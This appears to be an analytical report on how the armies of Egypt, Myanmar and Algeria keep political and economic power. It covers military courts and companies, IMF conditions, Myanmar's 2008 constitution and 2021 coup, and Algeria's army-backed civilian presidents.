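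The more the army is assigned to protect, the more cases military courts can try. Sayigh describes presidential decrees since 2014 that assigned the army to guard public facilities and infrastructure. Parliament made these powers permanent in January 2024. Military courts can now try civilians for offences against "the basic needs of the society", which cover food and fuel. In 2022 Sisi appointed the head of the military judiciary to the Supreme Constitutional Court, which rules on whether such laws are valid.

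Sayigh interprets the new wording of Article 200 as a concession to the army in return for accepting the change to presidential terms that let Sisi stay longer in office. On his account, it confirms that the officers may intervene to preserve the political order at their own discretion, without even the president's permission. The text is vaguer, giving the army a duty to safeguard the constitution without saying who decides when the constitution is in danger. In practice the generals would decide, as they did in 2011 and 2013, when they had no such clause. The clause would give them a legal argument for a third intervention but would add little to their power to carry one out.

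### A president without a ruling party

Sisi has replaced the defence minister several times, presumably with SCAF's consent, along with many other commanders, even though the clause on the defence minister should have made it hard for him to dominate the army. In 2017 he dismissed the chief of staff, Mahmoud Hegazy, a relative by marriage who had shown no outward sign of disloyalty. Brooks suspects that Hegazy was dismissed for putting the army before the president. *Sisi the Supreme* (Sayigh 2025) goes further and credits Sisi with preventing competing centres of power, which none of his predecessors managed. Sisi's closest advisers include his son Mahmoud, second in command of the General Intelligence Directorate, while SCAF's members belong to an outer circle.

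The army has still won some of its disagreements with Sisi. Sayigh reports that for a decade it resisted his attempts to sell shares in military companies, and that it opposed leasing Suez Canal facilities to the United Arab Emirates. It also reportedly vetoed proposals, which Sisi was inclined to accept, to resettle Palestinians from Gaza in Sinai in return for financial help. The defence ministry lost at least once, in 2024, when it had to give up coastal land for the Ras el-Hekma resort, an Emirati project that helped the government out of a financial crisis. Sisi chooses the commanders, but he has to bargain over matters that affect the whole officer corps.

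Sisi has done this without a ruling party, which is the biggest difference between his rule and that of Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak. Sayigh attributes this to Sisi's fear of repeating the experience of the NDP. Instead, the security agencies create and manage several loyal parties. They began with a youth programme, but it could not supply a national patronage network, so they turned to a party called Nation's Future. That party had too few local organisers to field 55,000 candidates in municipal elections, so in 2016 the agencies recruited NDP veterans into another body, which Nation's Future later absorbed. Nation's Future won a majority in both chambers of parliament in 2020. In August 2023 the General Intelligence Directorate assembled forty parties to endorse Sisi for another term before he had said he would stand.

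Former officials launched another loyal party, the National Front, in December 2024. In the parliamentary elections of late 2025, a single list of pro-government parties ran unopposed for half of the elected seats. Parliament now mostly passes what the president sends it. No party has an independent following, so none can challenge Sisi the way the Arab Socialist Union's leaders challenged Sadat.

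The drawback is that Sisi has few other supporters if the officers turn against him. Brooks notes that each of his predecessors built up some civilian support to balance the army, while Sisi has preferred to suppress civilian groups. He therefore has to keep the officers satisfied, mostly by economic means.

### What the army owns

Egypt's military economy began as compensation for the 1979 peace treaty with Israel, which left the army with less to do, although it also brought American military aid. Sadat set up the National Service Projects Organization to give the army a role, and its men jobs, in the civilian economy. Mubarak expanded the military economy partly to keep the army content on a shrinking budget by letting it earn its own money. He cut public spending from 62% of GDP in 1981 to 33% by the time he fell, according to Diwan, and military spending dropped from 8% of GDP in 1984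 to about 2% in 2015.

Under Sisi the number of military companies has more than doubled, to about a hundred. But Sayigh (2026), in *Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations*, argues that land now matters more than the companies, because the money comes mainly from land the army controls and either leases to private investors or develops with them. He calls this system landlord capitalism.

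| Body | What it owns or manages |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Military Production | About two dozen companies, mostly manufacturers |
| Arab Organization for Industrialization | Factories and joint ventures with Egyptian and foreign firms |
| National Service Projects Organization | Companies selling food, fuel and other goods; 29% of the company building Egypt's new capital |
| Armed Forces Engineering Authority | Construction of roads, housing and new cities for the government |
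| Armed Forces Land Projects Agency | Urban land and leases, including a 44-kilometre stretch of the Nile in Greater Cairo; 21.6% of the new capital's company |
| Future of Egypt | Reclaimed desert land, wheat imports, rice exports, lakes and fisheries |

This system depends on legal privileges. The defence ministry must approve civilian applications to use state land, and Sisi has designated most national highways, parts of both coasts and dozens of islands as strategic military areas. Investors can lease but not buy land in these areas. Ministries can award contracts to military bodies without competitive bids. Private partners cannot sue the army in civilian courts.

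The Future of Egypt agency has grown fastest. It began in 2017 as an air force land project, and by early 2025 an outlet affiliated with the intelligence service credited it with supervising half of the country's cultivated land. In July 2026 a new law made it nominally civilian and put it directly under Sisi. According to Sayigh, it also gained exemption from taxes and government regulations, its own pay scale and profit-sharing scheme, and two investment funds. The change could weaken the army's hold on the agency's revenue, because the president now controls the agency without going through the defence ministry.

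Officers benefit through pay, second careers and business opportunities. According to Sayigh, military salaries and pensions rose tenfold between 2014 and 2019, much faster than civil servants' pay. Senior officers can also expect a second career. The companies serve mainly to rotate them through well-paid posts, and a pool of retired officers moves between top jobs at state agencies. Others set up small firms and win subcontracts on projects the army manages, such as building a section of road or lining a canal. Sayigh adds that some profit from advance knowledge of plans for state land, and that the branches of the armed forces reportedly divide stretches of highway among themselves and collect unofficial payments from businesses there.

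These rewards are close to the change in payoffs that, in Geddes's game, would make an army prefer governing to returning to the barracks. It is less clear whether the system also protects officers who lose a dispute. Mubarak's commanders mostly kept their freedom and pensions, but Sami Enan, a former chief of staff, went to prison after he tried to run against Sisi in 2018.

### How large is the military economy?

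Estimates of the military's share of Egypt's economy range from about 2% of GDP, which Sisi claimed in 2016, to 40% or more in press reports. Middle East Quarterly's review of Sayigh's book, *Owners of the Republic* (2021), quotes his view that the share is much smaller than commonly believed.

Secrecy explains part of the range. Since 2021 it has been a crime to collect data about the armed forces' activities without the defence ministry's written consent. Even official figures can be inconsistent. The presidency's website put the cost of preparing a million feddans (about a million acres) of desert for farming at 8 billion Egyptian pounds, while Sisi has spoken of 200 to 250 billion for the same area.

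The other reason is that people count different things. A narrow count covers what military companies produce and sell. In July 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the number of these companies at 97, 73 of them industrial, according to *Eye on Debt*, an analysis by the Egyptian human rights group EIPR. Sayigh finds that their market share is modest in most sectors except steel and cement. Only a quarter of the companies under the Ministry of Military Production made a profit in 2019–2020.

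A broader count adds projects that the army manages but private contractors build. Military agencies managed 28% to 38% of publicly funded construction in 2019–2020, by Sayigh's figures, and construction makes up about 15% of GDP. Even if the state had paid for all construction in Egypt, the army's projects would have come to less than 6% of GDP (38% of 15%). Most of that money goes to the contractors, and the army keeps a management fee, which insiders put at 5% to 35% of a project's budget.

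The highest estimates are therefore very hard to defend as measures of output. Sayigh puts the private sector at roughly 75% of GDP, which leaves a quarter for the entire state, including schools, the Suez Canal and civilian companies. But output is a poor guide to power, because an agency that decides who may build on a coast or pump water in a desert can make or ruin a business without producing anything.

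The system also depends on borrowed money. Egypt received about $200 billion in loans, grants and politically motivated investment between 2013 and 2024, and debt service takes 64% of planned state spending in the 2026–2027 budget. According to Sayigh, the government borrows and repays the money while the president and the army spend it, so lenders ought to have some influence over the army's share.

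### What the IMF asked for and what Egypt did

The IMF approved its current loan programme in December 2022 and enlarged it to $8 billion in March 2024. The programme rests on Egypt's State Ownership Policy, which the IMF says is meant to significantly reduce the state's presence in the economy, "including military entities". The government also promised tax reporting and financial disclosure by military companies. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary criticises the IMF for saying little about those broader promises afterwards and using the ownership policy as its benchmark instead.

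A 2023 law ended tax exemptions for state companies, but military entities kept theirs. In July 2025, the IMF reported that there was still "very limited transparency" about the finances of state and military firms, according to Arab News' *IMF says Egypt makes mixed reform progress, cites state dominance of economy* (2025).

Asset sales have also gone slowly. The original target was $6.5 billion, according to Zawya's *Egypt to close 4 divestment deals worth $1.5bln under SOP*, and the government's plans at the end of 2025 included five military-owned companies. By July 2026, the government had raised about $526 million of the $1.5 billion that the IMF by then wanted. EnterpriseAM's *Gov't pushes to close out its IMF program before December* (2026) traces the $526 million to a wind farm and some finance ministry shareholdings, not to military companies. Officials have talked about selling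 shares in military companies since at least 2018, and Sayigh counts one partial success, in June 2026.

The IMF delayed several reviews and payments while it waited for reforms, but it did not stop the programme over the army's businesses. In July 2026 it released about $1.8 billion days after Sisi ratified the law on Future of Egypt, as The New Arab's *IMF unlocks about $1.8 billion for Egypt after reviews* reports. On 18 November its staff announced a deal on the final review, worth another $2.3 billion. The IMF's negotiator said that Egypt had committed to oversight, transparency and fair competition for state entities, including Future of Egypt, according to The National's *IMF reaches deal with Egypt to unlock $2.3bn* (2026). The executive board had not yet voted as of 25 November, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026). The programme expires on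 15 December, after which the IMF will have no payments left to withhold if Egypt ignores the commitment.

### The succession in 2030

Sisi's last permitted term ends in 2030. Calls to change the constitution again have grown since mid-2025, and i24NEWS's *Debate in Egypt over constitutional amendments* describes their spread from television presenters to politicians and senior legal figures. In 2025 and again in July 2026, Sayigh expected Sisi to seek another term.

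On 14 October 2026 Sisi said that no constitutional changes were planned but that the people alone would decide, and The National's *El Sisi says no changes planned for Egypt's constitution* (2026) interpreted this as leaving changes possible. Three days later he was much firmer, telling graduates of the Egyptian Military Academy that his departure was "completely settled", according to Gulf News' *Egypt's Sisi pledges to leave office when term ends in 2030*. The promise binds him only politically. Before he ran in 2014, he also denied having political ambitions, and a parliament of loyal parties could quickly pass an amendment if he changed his mind.

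Sisi's plans for the succession may be more informative than the promise. He said that the years to 2030 would be used to prepare a new generation of leaders, and that the Military Academy was training hundreds of prospective officials, ministers and presidential candidates. The next president may well be a civilian, but under this plan the army would have taught him and had years to assess him.

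## How has Myanmar's army used a constitution and a party to keep power?

Myanmar's generals have built two ruling parties and written a constitution to go with each, whereas Egypt's president governs without a ruling party. On 2 March 1962 General Ne Win overthrew the elected prime minister, U Nu, and began to govern through a council of senior officers. The council founded the Burma Socialist Programme Party (BSPP) that July and banned all other parties in 1964. Ne Win and about 20 colleagues retired from the army in 1972. In 1974 a new constitution made the BSPP the only legal party, and Ne Win became a civilian president.

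The political scientist Aurel Croissant, in *Transforming Civil-Military Relations* (2021), counts two periods of direct military rule, from 1962 to 1974 and from 1988 to 2010. After each, former officers governed as civilians, first until 1988 and then until 2015. The sequence has now occurred a third time, with the 2021 coup followed by Min Aung Hlaing's move to the presidency.

### From one party to the next

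The BSPP gave officers civilian careers for 26 years, but it was little help when the public turned against the government. In September 1987 Ne Win cancelled most of the country's banknotes without compensation, which wiped out many people's savings. Student protests the following March grew into a nationwide uprising by August. Ne Win resigned as party chairman, his successor lasted less than three weeks, and soldiers killed many demonstrators (a common estimate is 3,000). On 18 September General Saw Maung took power in the army's name, and the BSPP became an ordinary party called the National Unity Party. The current constitution still forbids the state to demonetise the currency (Constitute Project, *Myanmar 2008 (rev. 2015)*).

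Saw Maung's junta held an election in May 1990. Suu Kyi was under house arrest, but her party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), won 392 of 485 seats. The National Unity Party won about a fifth of the vote but only ten seats, because each seat went to the candidate with the most votes. The generals then said the country needed a new constitution first, and they never let the elected parliament meet.

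The generals built their next party differently, from a mass association. In 1993 the junta set up the Union Solidarity and Development Association, officially a social organisation so that civil servants could join. It eventually claimed more than 20 million members, many enrolled under pressure from employers or teachers. In 2010 the prime minister, Thein Sein, and about 20 other ministers retired from the army to lead a new party, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), which took over the association's offices and money. The NLD boycotted that year's election, and the USDP won more than three-quarters of the elected seats.

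### What the 2008 constitution reserves for the army

By then the generals had spent 15 years working on a constitution that would let them keep power even if they lost an election. They put it to a referendum in May 2008, days after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and announced that over 92% of voters had approved it. The constitution's basic principles give the armed forces a part in the "national political leadership role of the State" and make them its main guardian. The table lists the provisions that put these principles into practice.

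| Reserved power | How it works |
|---|---|
| Seats in parliament | The commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of the members of each chamber, all serving officers, and can replace them. |
| Ministries | He chooses the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The home affairs ministry controls the police. |
| Security council | The army holds six of the 11 seats on the National Defence and Security Council. |
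| The army's own affairs | The army administers itself and tries its own members. |
| Emergency powers | In an emergency that threatens the union or its sovereignty, the commander-in-chief can take over the state. |
| Immunity | Nobody can prosecute members of the former junta for what they did in office. |

The army holds six of the eleven seats on the security council, whatever the result of an election. These seats go to the commander-in-chief, his deputy, the three ministers he chooses and a vice-president nominated by the officers in parliament. A party that won every elected office would hold only the other five, which belong to the president, the other vice-president, the two speakers and the foreign minister. Because the council must approve the choice of commander-in-chief, an elected president cannot appoint one the army opposes. According to Croissant, the council must also approve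 any declaration of a state of emergency.

### How many seats the army needs

| | Lower house | Upper house | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected members | 330 | 168 | 498 |
| Appointed officers | 110 | 56 | 166 |
| All members | 440 | 224 | 664 |

To choose a president, three groups in parliament each nominate one candidate: the elected members of the lower house, the elected members of the upper house, and the army officers. All the members then vote together, and the two losers become vice-presidents, so the army is sure of at least a vice-president.

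When every seat is filled, 333 of the 664 votes guarantee the presidency. The officers cast 166 of them, so an army-backed party has to win only 167 of the 498 elected seats, just over a third. A party the officers oppose needs 333, almost twice as many.

Amending the constitution requires the votes of more than 75% of all members of parliament. Three-quarters of the 664 members is 498, which is also the number of elected members, so an amendment backed by all of them would still fail by one vote. In theory the elected members would need to persuade only one officer, but the commander-in-chief can replace any officer who wavers. Changes to the most important sections also require approval in a referendum by more than half of all eligible voters, not just of those who turn out.

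The NLD tried to amend the constitution in March 2020. It proposed deleting a clause that reserves parliament's defence and security committee for officers and lets civilians join only if necessary. The proposal got 412 votes, too few to pass, according to ConstitutionNet's *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020). The NLD's proposal to reduce the officers' share of seats in parliament in stages, from 25% to 5%, also failed.

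### The army's companies

The army also has an income that parliament doesn't control. It has two conglomerates, Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) and the Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC). A United Nations mission that had investigated the attacks on the Rohingya reported in 2019 that the two companies had at least 120 businesses between them, in fields from banking and insurance to construction, tourism and medicines. The companies and at least 26 of their subsidiaries held licences to mine jade and rubies. At least 15 foreign firms were in joint ventures with military businesses.

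The mission found that senior commanders, including Min Aung Hlaing, owned or influenced the two conglomerates. It concluded that the revenue made the army more independent of elected civilians, and it urged foreign companies to cut their ties. It could not say how much of the army's spending the conglomerates covered, because neither publishes full accounts. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on both conglomerates after the 2021 coup.

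The defence ministry owns the MEC, while MEHL has shareholders. Amnesty International examined company records in 2020 and found that these were about 380,000 serving or retired soldiers and some 1,800 military units and other military bodies. Egypt's military companies mainly reward senior officers, but MEHL also gave ordinary soldiers a small stake in the army's business.

### Where the safeguards failed

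The constitution was written on the assumption that the army's party, the USDP, could win a third of the elected seats, which seemed a modest target after 2010. The next table shows how far the party fell short in the following two elections. The totals vary because some areas could not vote.

| Election | Elected seats filled | USDP seats | USDP plus officers | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
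| 2010 (NLD boycott) | 493 | 388 | 554 | 330 |
| 2015 | 491 | 41 | 207 | 329 |
| 2020 | 476 | 33 | 199 | 322 |
| 2025–26 (NLD excluded) | 420 | about 341 | about 507 | 294 |

The generals were partly to blame for the USDP's poor result in 2015, because they had kept the electoral system that ruined the National Unity Party in 1990. The USDP won about 28% of the vote but only 8% of the seats. Under proportional representation, the same votes would have given it about 137 seats, and it would have needed only about 26 more votes in parliament to choose the president.

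The party's leadership also proved unreliable. Its chairman in 2015, Shwe Mann, was a retired general who had ranked third in the junta. He wanted to be president, cooperated with Suu Kyi and let parliament debate a lower threshold for constitutional amendments. In August, three months before the election, security forces surrounded the party's headquarters while Thein Sein's allies removed Shwe Mann as chairman. He illustrates Ben Hammou's point that a party can become a base for rivals.

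Once in office, the NLD found ways around the constitution that the officers could not block. The constitution bars anyone whose children are foreign citizens from the presidency, and Suu Kyi's sons are British. In 2016 her party therefore passed a law creating the post of state counsellor for her, with authority over the government. As an ordinary law, it needed only a simple majority, so it passed despite the officers' objections. In 2018 the government moved the department that runs local administration from the home affairs ministry to a civilian one. It also never formally convened the security council, so the army could not use its six votes there.

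None of this threatened the army's core privileges. The army kept its parliamentary seats, ministries and companies, and Min Aung Hlaing kept his command. The constitution had protected the army after it lost an election, as intended, but the army still overthrew the government in February 2021.

### Why stage a coup with a veto in hand?

Soldiers detained Suu Kyi and President Win Myint on 1 February, hours before the new parliament was due to meet. Under the constitution, the vice-president who came second in the presidential vote takes over if the presidency falls vacant. This was Myint Swe, a former general whom the officers had nominated. He declared a state of emergency and handed power to Min Aung Hlaing. But the presidency was not vacant, and Win Myint later testified that he had refused when officers told him to resign on health grounds.

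The constitution had still made the coup easier. Even when the army loses the presidency, the officers' 166 votes will usually put their nominee in second place, and so next in line for the presidency. The generals could therefore present a coup as a constitutional procedure.

Croissant distinguishes an army's formal prerogatives from *contestation*, the informal pressure it uses to get its way. He argues that an army with more prerogatives needs to rely less on contestation. Myanmar's army had some of the strongest prerogatives in the world but still resorted to the most extreme form of contestation.

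The army said it acted because of electoral fraud, claiming to have found more than ten million irregularities in the 2020 voter lists. The election commission rejected the claim, and independent observers had found no problems large enough to change the result. The USDP and the officers were also 123 votes short of a majority in parliament, far more than a few disputed seats could have supplied.

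Many analysts point to Min Aung Hlaing's ambition. He was due to retire at 65 in July 2021 and, according to an analyst quoted by Japan Today, had long wanted to exchange his command for the presidency. The 2020 election result ruled that out. His ambition explains the timing of the coup well, because the constitution protected the army's position but not that of a commander about to retire. His becoming president in 2026 is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because a general who had seized power for another reason would also have wanted a safe position afterwards.

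Ambition doesn't explain why the other generals went along. They may have feared what the NLD would do with a second landslide. The party could not amend the constitution, but it had shown that it could bypass parts of it. Croissant emphasises distrust and brinkmanship between the army and the NLD. In the last days of January, the army demanded an inquiry into the voter lists and a delay to the opening of parliament, and the NLD refused.

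The generals may also have expected the coup to carry little risk, because the army had crushed the 1988 uprising, ignored the 1990 election, and stayed in power for another two decades. Geddes's faction game adds a reason for officers to go along with the coup whatever they thought of the NLD. Once the commander had moved, an officer who opposed him risked prison and a split in the army.

The most plausible account combines these motives. Min Aung Hlaing had a personal deadline, his colleagues distrusted the NLD, and the emergency clause made a takeover look manageable. Nobody outside the army knows how much each mattered. But the army's veto could only block constitutional changes, and its leaders also wanted to choose the president.

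### The return to civilian form

The junta kept the 2008 constitution but extended its state of emergency beyond the usual limit. Under the constitution, a state of emergency lasts one year, and the security council can normally extend it twice, by six months each time. This one lasted four and a half years, until July 2025. The junta then held elections in three stages between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026.

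The NLD could not take part because the election commission had dissolved it in 2023, after it refused to re-register under a new law. Other opposition parties were barred or refused to compete on the junta's terms, and Suu Kyi was in prison. The authorities arrested 404 people under an election protection law, some for ordinary online posts, according to UN figures in Formosa Deportiva's *Forgotten conflicts* (2026). The junta also introduced proportional representation for part of the upper house, though the USDP hardly needed the help with the NLD gone.

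Because of the war, voting took place in only 263 of the 330 townships, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Straits Times' *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing criticises ASEAN, sets out government agenda* reports that the government later promised by-elections in 172 constituencies. These are spread across 102 townships, according to ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026). That is more than the 67 townships that had no vote, probably because voting covered only part of some others.

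Empty elected seats give the officers a larger share of the vote, because the commander-in-chief fills his quota even where fighting prevents an election. Parliament cast 584 votes for president in April 2026. If all 166 officers voted, they cast 28% of the votes, compared with the quarter they would have in a full parliament. If they all backed Min Aung Hlaing, he needed only 127 elected members for a majority. He won 429 votes, so at least 263 elected members voted for him.

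### President, commander and party

Min Aung Hlaing gave up a great deal of formal power when he handed the command to Ye Win Oo on 30 March. Ye Win Oo now has the right to appoint a quarter of parliament and three ministers. A quarter of either chamber can bring a charge against the president, so the commander's officers can begin an impeachment on their own. Removing the president requires two-thirds of each chamber. With every seat filled, the officers would need the support of 184 of the 330 elected members in the lower house and 94 of the 168 in the upper house. The commander and the USDP could remove Min Aung Hlaing only by acting together.

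He seems to have chosen his successor with this danger in mind. Ye Win Oo is a former intelligence chief who rose from army commander to commander-in-chief within weeks. Nation Thailand's *Min Aung Hlaing steps down as army chief* (2026) notes that he trained at the Officer Training School, whereas many senior officers attended the more prestigious Defence Services Academy. It also cites a think tank's view that he lacks broad leadership experience. A commander with few classmates among the senior officers and limited experience probably depends more on his patron than a popular general would. But this may not last, because he can now promote officers loyal to him.

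So far there is little public evidence of a quarrel between the two men. In October, Lieutenant General Than Htike became coordinator of the army, navy and air force, DVB reported, and the government nominated another general, Yar Pyae, as defence minister. By law the commander-in-chief chooses the defence minister. Knowing whether Ye Win Oo or Min Aung Hlaing really chose Yar Pyae would give outsiders a much better idea of who controls the army.

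The presidential vote isn't good evidence of a split either. The USDP and the officers together had about 507 members, so nearly 80 must have supported another candidate or stayed away, but both other candidates were pro-military. In 2011 Thein Sein received only 408 votes, although the army and its party had 554 members, and he had no serious trouble with the army afterwards.

Signs of friction with the party are clearer. A leadership dispute forced the USDP to postpone its congress as Min Aung Hlaing tried to increase his control over the party, according to Aung Zay and Sa Tun Aung's *Myanmar military proxy USDP postpones congress amid leadership rivalry* (2026). The congress met on 19 and 20 September. Min Aung Hlaing became a member, but the delegates re-elected Khin Yi, a former police chief whom he had reportedly tried to replace as chairman. DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity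 and Development Party* (2026) notes that the chairman had changed at every previous congress since 2011. The party's spokesman denied any tension.

Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026) reported two days after the congress that the old leaders still run the party. A source in another Radio Free Asia report describes hard bargaining between the party and Aung Lin Dwe, the speaker of parliament, which suggests that the president wanted more than he got. He may have settled for a deal because the constitution bars a president from party activities, so he could not have run the USDP openly. But he would not have had to bargain if he had fully controlled the party.

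If he loses influence over both the party and the commander, he could face the coalition needed to impeach him. Shwe Mann's removal in 2015 suggests that the side with the security forces would win a serious dispute, whatever the party's rules said.

### The civil war

The army controls the state's offices much more firmly than it controls the country. After the coup, soldiers shot at peaceful demonstrators, and many opponents took up arms. They formed People's Defence Forces, some of them under the National Unity Government set up by ousted politicians, and allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Thai PBS World's *Who gets to call it democracy?* counts more than 20 established ethnic armed organisations and over 600 resistance groups formed since the coup. By mid-2026 the war had killed about 100,000 people.

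The army came closest to defeat after October 2023, when an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked in northern Shan State. In 2024 the alliance captured Lashio, the site of a regional command headquarters, and the Arakan Army, a member of the alliance, overran most of Rakhine State in the west. The army began to recover in 2025 with the help of conscripts, drones and Chinese pressure on the northern rebels, who handed back Lashio and later the ruby-mining town of Mogok.

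Formosa Deportiva still reports that the army controls 21% of the country's territory and its opponents 42%, with the rest contested. These figures match a BBC study from late 2024, so they predate the army's recovery and probably understate its current share. They also measure land, so they don't reflect how many people live in the largest cities, which the army holds. The 67 townships that held no vote, a fifth of the total, are a rough minimum for the area outside the army's secure control in early 2026.

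In late 2026 the army's main campaigns were against the Arakan Army in Rakhine, the Kachin Independence Army in the north and the Karen National Union near the Thai border, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance*. He thought the army was trying to cut its opponents' supply routes and sources of revenue. In November state media announced that the army had captured a regional headquarters of the National Unity Government and ten other bases about 120 kilometres from Yangon. Business Standard could not confirm this independently, but nobody had challenged it (*Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases*).

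The army's opponents can still strike back. On 24 November DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that the Kachin Independence Army had cut a military supply route from Mandalay. Fighting also continued around Mogok a year after the rebels gave up the town, according to DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026).

The change to civilian government has not stopped the army's attacks on villages. Soldiers and allied groups burned at least 17,136 homes between January and November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia figures in Eurasia Review's *Myanmar Military’s Arson Campaign Continues Despite Transition To Civilian Government* (2026). They burned more than 10,000 of them between March and May, the months around Min Aung Hlaing's inauguration. The count for November was only 395, but it came from a different source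 and may have missed more homes.

Min Aung Hlaing plans to hold elections for the empty seats in April 2027 and a peace conference in February 2028. Before the elections, the army would have to retake many of the constituencies, and the USDP would probably win most of them if the NLD remained banned. Filling the seats would also bring the officers' share of parliament back down towards a quarter and make the president slightly more dependent on the party that resisted him in September.

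## How does Algeria's army rule through civilian presidents?

Algeria's presidents have been civilians since 1999, whereas Egypt and Myanmar have mostly made generals president. The army backed Abdelaziz Bouteflika for president that year and forced him out 20 years later. The army's political role goes back to the war of independence against France, in which Algerians formed an army before they had a state.

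### The army that came from across the border

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began the war against France in November 1954 and built an armed wing, the National Liberation Army. In 1957 the French closed the borders with Tunisia and Morocco with electric fences and minefields. Guerrillas inside Algeria ran short of weapons and suffered heavy losses, while the units outside the country grew into a regular army, which Colonel Houari Boumediene commanded from 1960. At independence in July 1962, the strongest Algerian force was therefore the army that had spent much of the war abroad.

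The FLN's leaders immediately fell out over who should govern. Boumediene backed Ahmed Ben Bella, a founder of the FLN who had spent more than five years in French prisons and had no troops of his own. The border army fought its way past rival guerrilla units to Algiers, and Ben Bella took office in September with Boumediene as defence minister. Ben Bella then tried to weaken Boumediene by removing his allies from the cabinet. In June 1965, when Ben Bella was about to dismiss the foreign minister, Bouteflika, Boumediene sent tanks into Algiers and arrested the president.

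Hugh Roberts (2007), in *Demilitarizing Algeria*, traces the habit of ruling through a weaker front man to the war of independence. When the FLN formed a provisional government in exile in 1958, its most powerful leaders would not accept one another as president, so they agreed on two civilians in turn, who had little power. Roberts contrasts this with Egypt, where Nasser planned the revolution with a handful of officers. Algeria's war involved tens of thousands of people across the country, many of whom could claim a share in the victory and therefore in power. Roberts thinks this made competition between factions unusually intense.

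The FLN became the only legal party, but it made few decisions. Under Boumediene, who ruled until he died in 1978, it had no central committee or political bureau and never held a congress. It supervised the trade unions and other mass organisations and defended whatever the government decided. After his death, some senior figures tried to turn it into a real ruling party. A congress in January 1979 gave it a large central committee and a 17-member political bureau, which were meant to take over strategic decisions from the army's commanders.

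The attempt lasted 16 months. In May 1980, after unrest in the Berber-speaking region of Kabylia, the commanders pushed a resolution through the central committee that let the new president, Colonel Chadli Bendjedid, choose the political bureau himself. He dropped several of its strongest members.

Soldiers also held many party and government posts. They filled about a third of cabinet posts in the 1960s, and nearly all the FLN's secretaries after 1965 had served in the liberation army, according to Federico Battera's *Variations among North African Military Regimes* (2021). That made it hard for civilians to use the party against the army. But Roberts says the party slightly restrained the commanders, because those who sat in its leading bodies had to respect the procedures of those bodies.

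### The election the army cancelled

Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and in October 1988 young people rioted in Algiers and other cities over shortages and unemployment. Soldiers fired into the crowds. The government admitted to 159 deaths, while other estimates are as high as about 500. In February 1989 Bendjedid introduced a constitution that ended the FLN's monopoly, and then legalised the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), which wanted an Islamic state. In June 1990 the FIS won more than half of the country's municipalities.

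The first round of the parliamentary election took place on 26 December 1991. A candidate with more than half the votes in a constituency won the seat, and the other constituencies were due to hold a runoff on 16 January.

| Party | Share of vote | Seats won in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic Salvation Front (FIS) | 47% | 188 |
| National Liberation Front (FLN) | 23% | 15 |
| Socialist Forces Front | 7% | 25 |
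| Others | 22% | 3 |
| Undecided until the runoff | | 199 |

The FIS needed only 28 of the remaining 199 seats for a majority in the 430-seat assembly. Only about a quarter of registered voters had chosen it, because four in ten stayed at home. The electoral system was partly responsible for its lead. The FLN had drawn the constituencies to favour rural areas where it expected to win, but it won half as many votes as the FIS and less than a tenth as many seats. Myanmar's generals made a similar mistake in 1990 and 2015.

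Bendjedid seemed willing to work with a parliament run by the FIS. On 11 January 1992 senior generals, led by the defence minister, Khaled Nezzar, made him resign. The High Security Council, a body of ministers and generals, cancelled the runoff the next day. It then handed the presidency to a five-man High State Committee, on which Nezzar was the only serving officer. Its chairman, Mohamed Boudiaf, was a founder of the FLN who had lived in exile for most of the time since independence, so nobody could blame him for the government's failures.

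Boudiaf denounced high-level corruption, and on 29 June a member of his guard shot him dead. An official inquiry first suspected a wider plot, but a court convicted only the gunman. Many Algerians suspect that generals ordered the killing, but nobody has proved it. Ali Kafi, a former colonel in the liberation army, then chaired the committee until its mandate ended in January 1994. Four of the committee's five members were civilians or long-retired fighters, but according to Roberts, the general staff and the intelligence chiefs made most of the decisions in these years.

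The government banned the FIS in March 1992 and sent thousands of its supporters to camps in the Sahara. Islamist armed groups attacked soldiers and police, and some later massacred whole villages. The security forces tortured and killed prisoners. MERIP's *From the Editors* (1995) put the dead at 20,000 to 30,000 by early 1995, most of them killed in 1994.

Estimates of deaths in the whole war range from about 44,000 to 200,000. Bouteflika spoke of 100,000 in 1999. Sayigh and Toronto's collection gives 200,000 civilian deaths, but other sources generally use that number for all the dead, including soldiers and insurgents. Nobody has made an independent count, and a 2006 decree discourages one by protecting the security forces from prosecution and making it a crime to use the war to damage the reputation of state institutions.

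### How presidents come and go

The next table leaves out interim presidents.

| Head of state | How he took office | How he left |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Ben Bella | The border army backed him in 1962. | Boumediene overthrew him in 1965. |
| Houari Boumediene | He led the 1965 coup. | He died in 1978. |
| Chadli Bendjedid | Commanders settled on him as a fellow officer in 1979. | Generals made him resign in 1992. |
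| Mohamed Boudiaf | Generals recalled him from exile in 1992. | A guard killed him less than six months later. |
| Ali Kafi | He replaced Boudiaf as committee chairman. | The committee's mandate ended in 1994. |
| Liamine Zeroual | The army's leaders chose him in 1994, and he won an election in 1995. | He gave up his term early, in 1999, after a struggle with other generals. |
| Abdelaziz Bouteflika | The army backed him in the 1999 election. | The army chief forced him out in 2019. |
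| Abdelmadjid Tebboune | He won an election that the army chief had insisted on, in 2019. | He is still in office. |

None of the seven presidents who left office was voted out. The real contest comes before the election, when senior officers agree on a candidate and the administration and loyal parties back him. In 1999 Bouteflika's six opponents withdrew the day before the vote because they believed the result had already been fixed.

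The army has limited sitting presidents mainly through appointments. According to Battera, it imposed its choice of chief of staff on presidents, even those who were officers. In 1990 Bendjedid also had to hand the defence ministry to Nezzar, and so lost control of the intelligence services. Two years later he had nobody in the security forces to help him resist the generals.

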